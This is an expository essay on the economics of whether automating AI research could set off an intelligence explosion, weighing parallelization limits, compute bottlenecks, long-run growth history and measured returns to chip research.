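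In Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), AI's effect on any research field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. Benchmarks mostly measure productivity and provide less information about which tasks remain unautomated. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues note that nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how tightly they would constrain progress.

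### Duplication and the limits of parallel work

Even if AI could do every task, a larger research workforce might have trouble finding different things to do. Jones's law represents this with λ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a value of about 0.75, so making discoveries ten times as fast takes about 21.5 times the research effort. Effort then has to grow 40% a year in that calculation to hold the tenfold pace as ideas get harder to find. With the same λ, a hundredfold rise in effort over one year speeds research up only about 30-fold.

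The calculation assumes, with little evidence, that λ stays the same as the workforce grows from twice to a hundred times its current size. A field whose staff grows by 4% a year takes about 18 years to double, and in that time it can found new subfields, train managers and build shared tools. An estimate of λ from such a field includes the benefit of these adjustments, but a thousandfold rise in a year might allow much less adjustment. If λ is 0.6 throughout, discoveries come 63 times as fast after a thousandfold rise in effort. If λ is 0.6 for the first tenfold rise and 0.3 after that, they come only 16 times as fast.

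*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, argues that Jones's law is likely to mislead at such extremes, partly because of the limits on parallel work. Chan and colleagues add that economists have validated models of this kind only against growth of a few percent a year.

Studies of universities and countries offer a little evidence that returns to the size of a research effort depend on its size. AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research*, a preliminary review of eight studies, reports that both country-level studies found mostly increasing returns, while results for universities were mixed. One of the country studies, on economics research, found increasing returns everywhere except the United States. AI Impacts suggests that efficiency might rise with size up to some threshold and fall beyond it. But the studies count papers, citations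 and patents, so two teams that publish the same discovery both get credit, even though λ should capture that duplication. The studies also compare institutions of different sizes rather than following one institution as it grows a thousandfold.

The most developed theory of the problem is in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026). Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, starts by contrasting research with ordinary production. A second factory can usefully repeat what the first one does, but a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing. More researchers therefore help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

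The standard models allow diminishing returns to extra researchers, but they also imply that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. Trammell finds this implausible. He imagines engineers trying to raise the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Better tools would change this. For example, an accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once.

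Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", and he counts the software that coordinates teams of AI agents as an example. In his model, effective research input is whichever is scarcer, the raw input or the technology for using it in parallel. He distinguishes these cases:

- Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs. The usual condition for an explosion then still applies.
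- It improves more slowly than research inputs but fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of research. An explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- It improves only fast enough to support exponential growth. Automation may then raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Suppose a one percent rise in A raises the amount of research that can usefully run in parallel by π percent, and that research has reached this limit. The total elasticity is then 1 − β + πλ, which exceeds one when π is above 1/r. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5 whatever the value of π, but each doubling of A takes 13% less time than the last if π is 1, 5% less if π is 0.8, and 7% more if π is 0.5.

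Trammell thinks a shortage of research inputs has usually limited progress more than the ceiling on parallel work has. If so, past estimates of r would not reflect that ceiling. He concludes that a historical r below one is still evidence against an explosion on fixed inputs, but a historical r above one is no longer enough to show that an explosion would happen.

A laboratory couldn't run every possible experiment at once, however many chips it had. Trammell gives the extreme case of a model with ten trillion one-bit parameters. It has 2 to the power of ten trillion possible settings, and storing them all would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe. Realistic research has a more ordinary limit, because some of the computations in an experiment must wait for earlier ones. Extra chips allow more experiments side by side but don't shorten any of them. *The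 Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2026) describes a class of problems, including some mathematical reasoning and physical simulation, that need a sequence of dependent steps and that parallel computation can't efficiently speed up.

The other limit is coordination. A million AI researchers have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and spread out over promising directions. Trammell thinks they may find this much easier than people do. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. The switch to AI researchers could therefore bring a large one-time increase in how much research can be done in parallel.

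How much a single jump helps depends on π. Suppose the jump lifts the ceiling to a thousand times the research effort then available, and the ceiling doesn't rise again. The ceiling binds once A has grown a thousandfold if π is 1, but only after a millionfold rise if π is 0.5. A limit that distant might never matter, because some other constraint would probably bind first.

Trammell also lists ways for automation to speed up research without adding researchers. Individual AI systems could become more intelligent and develop better judgement about which ideas to pursue. They presumably wouldn't leave to start competing companies. Developers could also eventually make them more varied in outlook than a human team, although copies of today's models have strongly correlated biases. To illustrate why variety matters, Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics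 more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, such as making a small language model more efficient to train, and measuring how progress changes with group size. The experiment would need to separate the effects of crowding and of ideas running out, which are mixed together in the historical record. Researchers could also learn something about π by repeating the experiment with better coordination tools.

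### Delays that do not shrink

Some steps in research take about the same time however many researchers there are. Suppose each new generation of a model takes nine months of research and then a three-month training run, and that more researchers shorten only the research. With ten times as many researchers, the cycle falls from 12 months to 3.9, and with a hundred times as many, it falls to just under 3.1. Adding researchers can never make the cycle more than four times as fast. This is the CES formula again with σ = 0.5, but here the fixed input is the training run. The share of research labour falls from 75% to 23% after the tenfold increase.

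Frontier training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers can work around this by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training run, or by training more efficiently so that a model reaches a given capability sooner. Each generation could also be a bigger step than the last, since a larger workforce would have more improvements ready when a run begins. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much these workarounds can help.

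Physical work is harder to speed up than cognitive work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of human drug trials, and adds that physical labour will increasingly hold research back unless it grows in line with cognitive labour. New chips depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years, which is a large part of why forecasts of very rapid growth focus on software.

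A delay like this puts a floor under the generation time. In a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord recounts, AI researchers take over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. If one of the first two years goes to building a factory, and that part never gets shorter, the doublings take 2 years, 1.5, 1.25 and so on, and growth ends up only twice as fast as at the beginning. (The model also ignores the rising difficulty of research, which would slow things further.)

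Delays of this kind have little effect when growth is slow. If a technology improves by 3% a year and new designs take two years to reach researchers, their tools are about 6% worse than the newest designs. If it improves by 200% a year, continuously compounded, the newest designs are about 55 times as good as the tools in use. An economist could therefore estimate r quite accurately from decades of slow growth without learning that the delay existed.

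### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

Most of the argument about software progress on a fixed stock of chips concerns compute for experiments. Tom Davidson of Forethought set out both sides in 2025 in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post he describes as "thrown together quickly". The objection he addresses begins with the fact that machine learning researchers have to run experiments to find out what works. As ideas get harder to find, they need more experiments.

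Epoch AI's economic version of the objection applies the CES formula to the speed of software progress. Davidson gives labour and compute equal weight at the start, so unlimited AI labour could speed up progress by a factor of at most 2 raised to the power 1/|ρ|. One estimate for US manufacturing puts σ at about 0.7, which implies that software could never progress more than about six times as fast as today. The estimates Davidson had heard of put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which gives limits from about 2 to about 100 times today's speed.

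Davidson thinks these estimates apply poorly to AI research. They come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also cover only the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster too. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

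He adds that σ tends to be higher over longer periods, because firms reorganise. If a factory suddenly gets twice as many workers, they crowd round the same machines at first, but over the years the owners find ways to use the extra workers. AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days. This seems plausible for software, but reorganising still requires experiments, so the bottleneck may partly remain.

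Davidson's more direct replies are that researchers with abundant labour and scarce compute could run smaller experiments and extrapolate from them, choose ideas more carefully, design better tests and stop unpromising ones early. They could also shift effort towards improvements that need little experimental compute, such as better software around an existing model. The CES formula treats research as limited by its scarcest input, whereas Davidson thinks AI may have several separate routes to progress, of which only one has to work. For these reasons he finds a maximum speed-up below tenfold implausible and one below thirtyfold somewhat implausible, and he thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. These estimates are judgements based on conversations with researchers, and he grants that a sceptic could simply accept a low maximum.

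The reply about smaller experiments has the largest consequences. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. AI labour and experiments then grow together, AI labour's share stays constant, and the compute bottleneck disappears from the model even if σ is low. A sceptic can answer that useful experiments are close in size to the largest training runs. Davidson defines a near-frontier experiment as one that uses 1% of the compute of a frontier training run. More efficient software doesn't let a laboratory run more of these, because it makes the frontier model more capable for the same compute.

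Davidson answers that over the past decade training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. A commenter on the post pointed out that a single company could have kept its own number of these experiments steady by raising its total compute budget, which makes the history weaker evidence than Davidson suggests.

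The disagreement is mainly about how many more useful experiments a fixed stock of chips supports when software improves. Suppose a one percent rise in A raises that number by e percent. With σ below one, the scarcer input eventually limits research effort, so sustained acceleration requires e to exceed 1/r, or two thirds if r is 1.5. The same condition applies to π. The value of e is zero if every useful experiment has to stay near the frontier, and one if experiments at a fixed level of capability remain informative. Chan and colleagues regard the question as open because very small experiments already allow some extrapolation but may reveal little about what works at much larger scales.

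Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, raised another objection to the CES model. The formula treats labour and compute symmetrically, so it should also describe periods when compute grew faster. By his estimate, compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and human labour by three or four. If ρ were −0.4, the ratio of compute's share to labour's share should have fallen by a factor of 40 to 100. Laboratories would then be spending a shrinking part of their budgets on compute, which they plainly aren't.

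Davidson found this compelling against the simple model and moved further towards values of ρ above −0.2. He thought it was weaker if the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has changed far less than total compute. Greenblatt also imagined a company with all of OpenAI's resources, but whose researchers think ten times more slowly and are no better than OpenAI's median employee. If that company would progress about ten times more slowly, it would be an odd coincidence for the gains from better researchers to stop exactly at today's level. Davidson considers this the best argument against the near-frontier version, but not a decisive one. It doesn't rule out a limit on how many experiments can be run one after another in a day, because that limit doesn't depend on the quantity of compute.

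High values of ρ don't rule out a bottleneck either. Under Davidson's formula, a thousandfold increase in labour makes progress about 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if it is 0, although he suggests that this difference in ρ matters little until AI labour has grown about 100,000-fold. If ρ is −0.2, labour's share also drops from 50% to 20%, so r would have to exceed 5 for growth to keep accelerating. With a lower r, a sudden supply of AI researchers could make progress ten times as fast, but progress would then slow down.

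Davidson put the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. An explosion here means that effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by software efficiency) grows at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

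## What the long record of economic growth shows

The world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, while its earliest doublings probably took thousands of years, as David Roodman explains in an essay for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. Growth therefore accelerated enormously, but it has stopped accelerating in recent decades. By the total-elasticity test, the economy may have had increasing returns for a long time and then stopped having them. People did all the research, which limits the comparison with AI, but this is still the largest acceleration available to study.

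### Population and invention

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined two older ideas to explain the acceleration. Following Malthus, he assumed that better technology leads to more people rather than richer people, because population grows until income per person returns to its old level. He also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something. Since everyone can use the same invention, a larger population improves technology faster, and better technology then supports a still larger population.

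If land accounts for a third of output, a 1% rise in the technology level A supports about 3% more people at the same income. In the simplest version of Kremer's model, the growth rate of A is proportional to population, so the population growth rate is too. A world of 200 million people should grow twice as fast as a world of 100 million.

Kremer tested this on population estimates from one million BC to 1990, divided into 37 periods. Annual population growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. The line accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Much of that fit comes from recent periods, because population and its growth rate were both largest then. When he weighted the periods to allow for their different lengths, the share of variation explained fell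 to 62%, though the slope barely changed.

He also compared the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 their ranking by technology matched their ranking by land area, and therefore presumably by initial population. The odds of a match by chance are 1 in 24. Tasmania, the smallest of the four, had lost the ability to make bone tools.

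This comparison is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. When Kremer set the model to match the Old World's population density in 1500, it predicted about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, but the estimate in his source is 0.36. The four regions also differ in many ways besides area.

### Steady acceleration or a few jumps

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, modelled gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Without its random shocks, his equation is

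growth rate of Y = s Y^B

where Y is world product and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, growth accelerates as the economy expands, and the total elasticity of output is 1 + B. Roodman fitted the equation to estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019, with shocks to represent events such as plagues and wars.

In Roodman's model, half of the simulated paths that start in 2019 reach infinite output by 2047. He regards it as a paradox that a good description of the past implies an impossible future, and he doesn't offer the result as a forecast. Adding randomness to the model didn't remove the paradox.

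He also checked whether one equation fits the whole period. Using only the data up to 1700, he simulated growth to 1820 and found that actual world product was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. He then added the 1820 figure and did the same for 1870, and so on. The results for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, while all four results since 1990 were low. If the equation were right, the results would be spread evenly across the percentiles. A constant B therefore gives too little acceleration for the nineteenth century and too much for recent decades.

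In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson instead fitted similar data with a few long periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. In his preferred version, world product doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it is moving towards a doubling time of 6.3 years under industry.

A simple sum of four exponentials fitted Hanson's 54 data points with an average error of 1.8%, against 10% for the best hyperbola (the curve that accelerates to infinity at a fixed date). Some of that advantage comes from flexibility, because four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three. Growth since then has not moved towards the 6.3-year figure. Hanson put the doubling time at roughly 15 years when he revised the paper in 2000, and the next doubling took 19 years.

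If growth accelerated steadily, increasing returns to research were normal for thousands of years. If it moved between exponential modes, the growth rate was stable most of the time and rose only during short transitions, which would have been as hard to foresee as the takeoff in Koppl's combinatorial model. Hanson extrapolated from the past transitions to a possible new mode, within a century, in which the economy doubles every few weeks. His extrapolation rests on only two transitions between economic modes, so it is closer to an illustration than an estimate.

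In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel examined the claim that growth was roughly proportional to the level of output until the twentieth century. He argued that the early data are too poor to distinguish steady acceleration from a few jumps. Roodman, in a comment on Garfinkel's post, thought the claim was worded too precisely, because growth is proportional to output only when B = 1 but also accelerates at lower values of B. This correction is fair, but poor data make B hard to estimate whatever its value.

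Kremer's own population table supports Garfinkel. Between 1000 BC and 200 BC, population rose from 50 million to 150 million, or about 0.14% a year. Over the next twelve centuries, population stayed above 150 million, but it grew below that rate in every period and at times not at all. One could read this as steady acceleration interrupted by bad luck, or as the end of the surge that followed farming.

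The three studies are also less independent than they look. Kremer and Hanson both took most of their population figures after 10,000 BC from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who half-jokingly admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky." Roodman's series begins with the same population of four million, multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. For the centuries before direct estimates of output begin, Hanson (2000) relied on a relation between population growth and income observed from roughly 1850 to 1950. The early figures for "world product" are therefore mostly estimates of population.

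Strong evidence shows that growth is much faster now than in antiquity. It is much less certain that the acceleration came from one constant feedback, as Kremer's model implies.

### Why the acceleration ended

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated the world population curve and found that it reached infinity in 2026. They gave the date as Friday 13 November, apparently as a joke. The population growth rate instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

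The leading explanation for why growth stopped accelerating is that higher output stopped leading to faster population growth, a change that Kremer's fuller model includes. Population can grow only so fast, so once technology improves quickly enough, births can't keep up and income per person rises. Extra income leads to more surviving children when incomes are low, but families tend to have fewer children when incomes are high, perhaps because parents' time has become more valuable and education costs more. Accelerating growth therefore eventually raises incomes enough to slow population growth, which ends the acceleration.

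This can happen with no change in the returns to research. Kremer assumed that productivity now grows by 2% a year and population by 1%, and that population growth was proportional to population in the earlier era. Together these imply λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, so r is 2. When a 1% rise in A brought 3% more people, the total elasticity was 1 − 0.6 + 3 × 1.2, or 4.0. Once population stopped responding to technology, it fell to 1 − 0.6, or 0.4, so growth switched from increasing to decreasing returns while λ, β and r stayed the same.

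In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu, an economist, calls this account compelling because it covers both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed. He adds that the historical data aren't very good.

Another account also fits the record. Kremer points out that the time series can't separate the effect of more people on discovery from the effect of better technology. Population would have followed the same path if the number of people had no effect on discovery and each 1% rise in A raised the rate of discovery by about 4%, which is a β of about −3. β can't be −3 today, because productivity has roughly doubled since the war, which would have raised its growth rate eightfold, and no such rise occurred. But β could have been −3 until recently and then risen, in which case the returns to research did change.

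Kremer thought this less plausible, partly because systematic science should have made discoveries build on one another more than before. The isolated regions are also evidence against it. Some economic historians instead give institutions the main role, and think neither population nor the stock of ideas would be enough to explain the change.

### How much harder ideas have become to find

The best-known measurement for the modern period comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. To count researchers, they divide research spending by the wage of skilled workers, so equipment and support staff are included in proportion to their cost. For the whole US economy, they measure technology by total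 factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) found that research effort had grown much faster than productivity, so research productivity had fallen steeply. Assuming λ is one, it estimated β at 3.1 for the whole economy and 0.4 for productivity in the semiconductor industry. The whole-economy estimate gives an r of 0.32 and implies that keeping the same growth rate after productivity doubles takes 8.6 times as much research.

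This r is about a sixth of the one implied by Kremer's numbers, mostly because the two estimates use different inputs. Kremer used total population, which has grown half as fast as productivity. Bloom and his co-authors used the amount of research, which has grown about three times as fast as productivity. Using population wrongly attributes to population growth the progress that came from moving a larger share of people into research.

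Charles Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only 0.3 percentage points of the 2% annual growth of the past 75 years, as reported in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024). The rest came from better education, better use of resources and a rising share of effort devoted to research, none of which can continue for ever. The lower r is more relevant for a forecast about multiplying the number of researchers.

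The modern estimate of r, 0.32, is compatible with the acceleration of growth in the Malthusian era, but the early record doesn't confirm it. With β at 3.1, λ at one and land at a third of output, the total elasticity is 1 − 3.1 + 3, or 0.9. That is below one, so growth should have slowed. But Kremer called a third a generous estimate of land's share. At a tenth, with capital growing in step with output, a 1% rise in A supports about 10% more people. The total elasticity is then 7.9, and growth should have accelerated.

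### Research spread over more products

Bloom and his co-authors interpret falling research productivity as a sign that ideas get harder to find. Another school of growth theory, which Phil Trammell describes in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, explains it differently. In its models, a research team of constant size can improve a given product at a constant exponential rate forever. But as population grows, entrepreneurs create more products, and research spreads across them. If research and the number of products both double, each product improves no faster than before.

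This would make the measured r low even if no product had become harder to improve. Bloom and his co-authors tried to rule out this explanation by examining particular products and industries, and found that research effort had to grow within those too. But according to Trammell, Philippe Aghion and colleagues replied in 2025 that this finding fits the second-wave view if entrepreneurs abandon a product once it becomes hard to improve and replace it with a new one.

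Some statistical studies support the second-wave view. Almeida and colleagues describe one by James Ang and Jakob Madsen, who used data on 26 countries from 1870 to 2010 and allowed for the growing variety of products. They found that a 1% rise in the stock of knowledge raised the rate of discovery by 0.98%, which puts β near zero. Klüppel and Knott (2023), using a more direct measure of research productivity, estimated between 1.02% and 1.24%, which would make β slightly negative. They agreed that aggregate research productivity has fallen, but suspected this was because firms have become worse at organising research.

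Fort and colleagues argued in 2025 that growth, rather than ideas, has become harder to find, because inventions now do less to raise economic growth. If they are right, the β of 3.1 overstates how hard discovery has become, but automating discovery would also raise growth less than a low β suggests.

Trammell thinks that rising difficulty explains most of the decline in research productivity. He also found a strange implication in almost all second-wave models. If growth slows only because research is spread across too many products, concentrating it on fewer would make growth explosive, even without more researchers. Any country, or even a large firm acting alone, could have tried this.

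Trammell sees two possible explanations. The limits on parallel research that he describes elsewhere may cap how fast any team can improve a single product. Even then, full automation would raise growth without limit, because robots would build more robots at an ever faster rate, but the rise might be slow. The other explanation, which he thinks much less plausible, is that the economy has been wasting an enormous amount of research on slightly different products, so AI researchers could speed up growth just by coordinating better.

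### When machines can replace labour

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that if AI could replace human labour, the whole economy would be much closer to explosive growth than its r of 0.32 might suggest. Economists call an input accumulable if an economy can make more of it by investing its output. Machines are accumulable, but labour hasn't been since population stopped rising with income. AI workers would be accumulable, so investing in them would restore the feedback that the fall in birth rates removed.

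As in the simple economy described earlier, growth is explosive when r plus α (the elasticity of output with respect to capital) exceeds one. The table applies r = 0.32 to three cases. Its last column shows how much output eventually rises when capital and cumulative research both double.

| Case | α | α + r | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human workforce of fixed size | 0.33 | 0.65 | 1.6-fold |
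| AI replaces labour, land earns 5% of income | 0.95 | 1.27 | 2.4-fold |
| AI replaces labour, no fixed inputs | 1.00 | 1.32 | 2.5-fold |

Replacing labour with machines moves the economy from decreasing to increasing returns, even though ideas keep getting harder to find at the same rate. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* gives the same reason for expecting growth to accelerate. If doubling all the machines doubles output, almost any positive r is enough for acceleration, because better ideas only have to add a little. This result therefore depends less on r than the software forecasts do.

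An economy can have increasing returns for decades before its growth looks explosive. Suppose λ and α are both one, and fixed shares of output go to investment and research. The growth rate of capital then doubles each time the capital stock grows 8.6-fold. This takes 31 years if capital starts out growing at 5% a year, and about five years if it starts at 30%.

Growth might also become very fast without new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu use the cost of computing and the brain's rate of computation to estimate that an AI equivalent to one worker might cost about $15,000 to build. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could grow by more than 30% a year just by adding AI workers and equipment. The estimate assumes that AI software is as efficient as the brain.

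Scarce land would weaken the feedback but not necessarily stop it. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, consider an economy where technology improves at a constant rate and land earns 5% of income. When capital replaces labour, the growth rate rises from about 1.5 times the rate of technological progress to 20 times, but growth stays exponential. In the table, where faster output also funds more research, land lowers the sum only to 1.27. A fixed input that was harder to replace would eventually halt the acceleration.

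Historical data can support only part of this argument. They show that growth accelerated while higher output could increase the population, and they provide rough estimates of r for human research that grew by a few percent a year. We can't use them to determine how closely AI will substitute for labour, or whether λ would stay the same if the research workforce grew tenfold in a year. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

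Almeida and colleagues reach a more sceptical conclusion from simulations that use published parameter values. In their second model, AI knowledge makes human researchers more productive in ordinary research, and ordinary knowledge does the same for AI research. They set λ to 0.8 in both sectors and use Bloom's β of 3.1 for ordinary ideas and 0.4 for AI. If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, ordinary knowledge settles at 1.6% annual growth and AI knowledge at 5.2%. They conclude that an explosion would require unlikely parameter values, chiefly ones that make ideas easier to find over time.

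Their own stability condition is less demanding than that. Growth can explode if the product of the two βs is below the product of the two λs, which is 0.64. Their values give a β product of 1.24, but a β of 1.5 for ordinary ideas would lower it to 0.60, enough for growth to explode even though ideas would still be getting harder to find in both sectors. More importantly, the number of researchers in the model follows the human population. AI helps researchers but never replaces them, so the model leaves out the feedback that Erdil and Besiroglu's argument depends on.

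In 2021, William Nordhaus instead looked in economic statistics for signs that information technology was about to set off explosive growth. He reasoned that if it were, trends such as accelerating productivity and a rising share of income going to capital should already be visible. He concluded that a singularity was "not near".

Nordhaus's tests can detect a gradual change but may give little warning of a sudden one. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines could already do every job but cost too much to build. As long as wages are low enough, firms build none of them, growth is steady, and workers' share of income is constant, so Nordhaus's tests would show nothing unusual. Once wages rise enough for the machines to pay for themselves, additional machines can replace workers one for one, and growth begins to accelerate.

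## Measured returns in computer hardware

The same method gives an r of about 0.3 for the whole US economy and about 5 for computer chips. Chip making has needed more and more researchers, but chips have improved much faster than the research effort has grown. This matters for AI forecasts because cheaper computing lets a laboratory run more AI researchers for the same money.

### The record since 1971

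In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), the working-paper version of their 2020 article, Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured progress in chips by Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a processor doubles about every two years. This is a continuously compounded growth rate of 35% a year. They measured research effort as they did for the whole economy, using the R&D spending of 30 chip firms and 11 chip-equipment makers.

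Between 1971 and 2014, research effort rose 18-fold, or 6.8% a year, while the rate of progress is assumed to have stayed constant at 35% a year. A given amount of research therefore contributed an eighteenth as much to the growth rate in 2014 as in 1971. With λ set to one, β is 6.8 divided by 35, or about 0.2, and r is about 5. Over those 43 years, the transistor count doubled between 21 and 22 times, rising about three-million-fold, while research effort doubled just over four times.

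Research productivity fell by 5.3% a year in the US economy as a whole, and it fell faster in chips, even though β is far lower there. The yearly decline equals β times the growth rate of the technology, and transistor counts grew more than 20 times as fast as the economy's productivity. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips rose so quickly that firms found it worth paying for the extra research.

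The yearly decline is therefore a poor guide to r. By one of their measures, the productivity of research on corn yields fell 6.2% a year, almost the same rate as for research on chips. But corn yields rose slowly, so β was 4.5 and r only about 0.2.

### If AI did the chip research

Suppose AI systems did all the chip research, and their number rose in proportion to the transistor count. With β at 0.2, each doubling of the transistor count would require 15% more research to keep the growth rate constant, but would also double the amount of research being done. The total elasticity would be 1 − 0.2 + 1, or 1.8. If the first doubling took two years, the first five would take 4.4 years instead of ten.

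That pace depends on λ being one. If λ is 0.5, the same data give a β of 0.1, so r is still 5, but the five doublings take 6.2 years. Bloom and colleagues also expect λ to be lower when research expands suddenly.

Chip research also needs laboratories, test equipment and materials. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) takes these into account. Its starting point is an r of about 5 for all inputs to hardware research, based on evidence from Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Forethought then makes several adjustments:

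- If human thinking accounts for 60% of the inputs and AI replaces only that part, r falls to about 3.
- Better chips allow developers to train more capable models as well as run more copies, which might double r to about 6.
- Researchers will have used up more of the easy discoveries by then, which lowers r to perhaps 4.
- Experts believe current chip technology is approaching its limits, which lowers r further, though Forethought thinks it would still be comfortably above one.

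Forethought estimates, very roughly, a 65% chance that better chip technology alone could sustain accelerating progress, leaving aside regulation and other human constraints. The doubling of r from 3 to 6 is the weakest step, because it depends on how much extra research a more capable model can do. Without that doubling, reducing r by the same proportion to account for used-up discoveries would leave it at about 2, before any allowance for physical limits.

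AI labour's 60% share of research could also fall. If AI labour multiplied while the supply of test equipment stayed fixed, equipment would become the scarce input. With r at 5, returns remain increasing until AI labour's share falls to 20%. That happens after AI labour has grown sixfold if the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5, and nearly 8,000-fold if σ is 0.83. Returns can therefore stay increasing under much tighter bottlenecks when r is high than when it is just above one. Construction delays would still slow the feedback loop, because new chip designs add no AI researchers until someone manufactures the chips.

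### Which researchers to count

The estimate of r depends on which firms' research counts as chip research. Bloom and colleagues tried several definitions, and dividing 35% by the growth rate of research under each one gives these values of r.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's R&D, weighted by the share of its patents that are for semiconductors | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
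| The same, with less weight on conglomerates and makers of memory and other specialised chips | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| All R&D of chip firms, with less weight on conglomerates and makers of specialised chips | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only, weighted by patents | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so the last row mostly reflects Intel's growth from a small firm into a large one. The other rows give estimates of r between 4.6 and 7.3.

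All these counts leave out research in other fields that helped chip makers, such as materials science. Bloom and colleagues argue that such spillovers don't undermine their claim that ideas are getting harder to find, because outside help would make research productivity rise and they found that it fell. The argument is good, but the spillovers still make r look too high. If growing knowledge from other fields contributed as much to progress as the growth of chip research did, r for chip research alone would be about 2.6.

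Other errors could make the estimate of r too high or too low. If the data miss some research from the early 1970s, effort grew more slowly than it appears to have, and the true r is higher. Bloom and colleagues included firms that have since declined, such as Fairchild, to reduce this problem. Dividing spending by wages can also mismeasure effort in a large field. Ekerdt and Wu, cited by Erdil and colleagues, argue that it may not fully correct for new hires being less productive than the average researcher.

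### Which quality of a chip to measure

Bloom and colleagues counted transistors per chip, which is easy to track over decades, but the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on computations per dollar. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* includes price in its definition of Moore's Law, as a doubling of the transistors that fit on a chip *for the same price*. If the price of a chip rose by 10% a year, transistors per dollar would grow by 25% a year instead of 35%, and r would fall from 5.1 to 3.7.

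If progress is measured by the industry's productivity, the β of 0.4 from the 2020 article by Bloom and colleagues implies an r of 2.5. Using the main count of research effort, r is above one for any measure of chip quality that doubles in less than about ten years. Most common measures have doubled much faster than that over the long run, though some have been slower for part of the time.

The clearest example is clock speed, which largely stopped rising in the mid-2000s. An analyst who had used it as the technology level A would have concluded that r had fallen to almost zero. Transistor counts kept growing because designers used the extra transistors for more processor cores and memory. Bloom and colleagues mention a shift in chip design from speed towards saving energy, but they count transistors throughout.

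The end of rising clock speeds mattered less for AI than for many older programs, because the calculations in neural networks split easily across many cores. But it made steps that must run one after another harder to speed up. A single r for "hardware" does not capture this difference, which would matter if automated research came to depend on long chains of experiments.

### Whether the returns stayed stable

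The estimate of 5 is an average over 43 years. The series behind it can't show whether r changed in that time, because Bloom and colleagues assumed that progress continued at 35% a year throughout. Any slowdown would mean a lower r and, as they point out, would strengthen their conclusion that research had become less productive.

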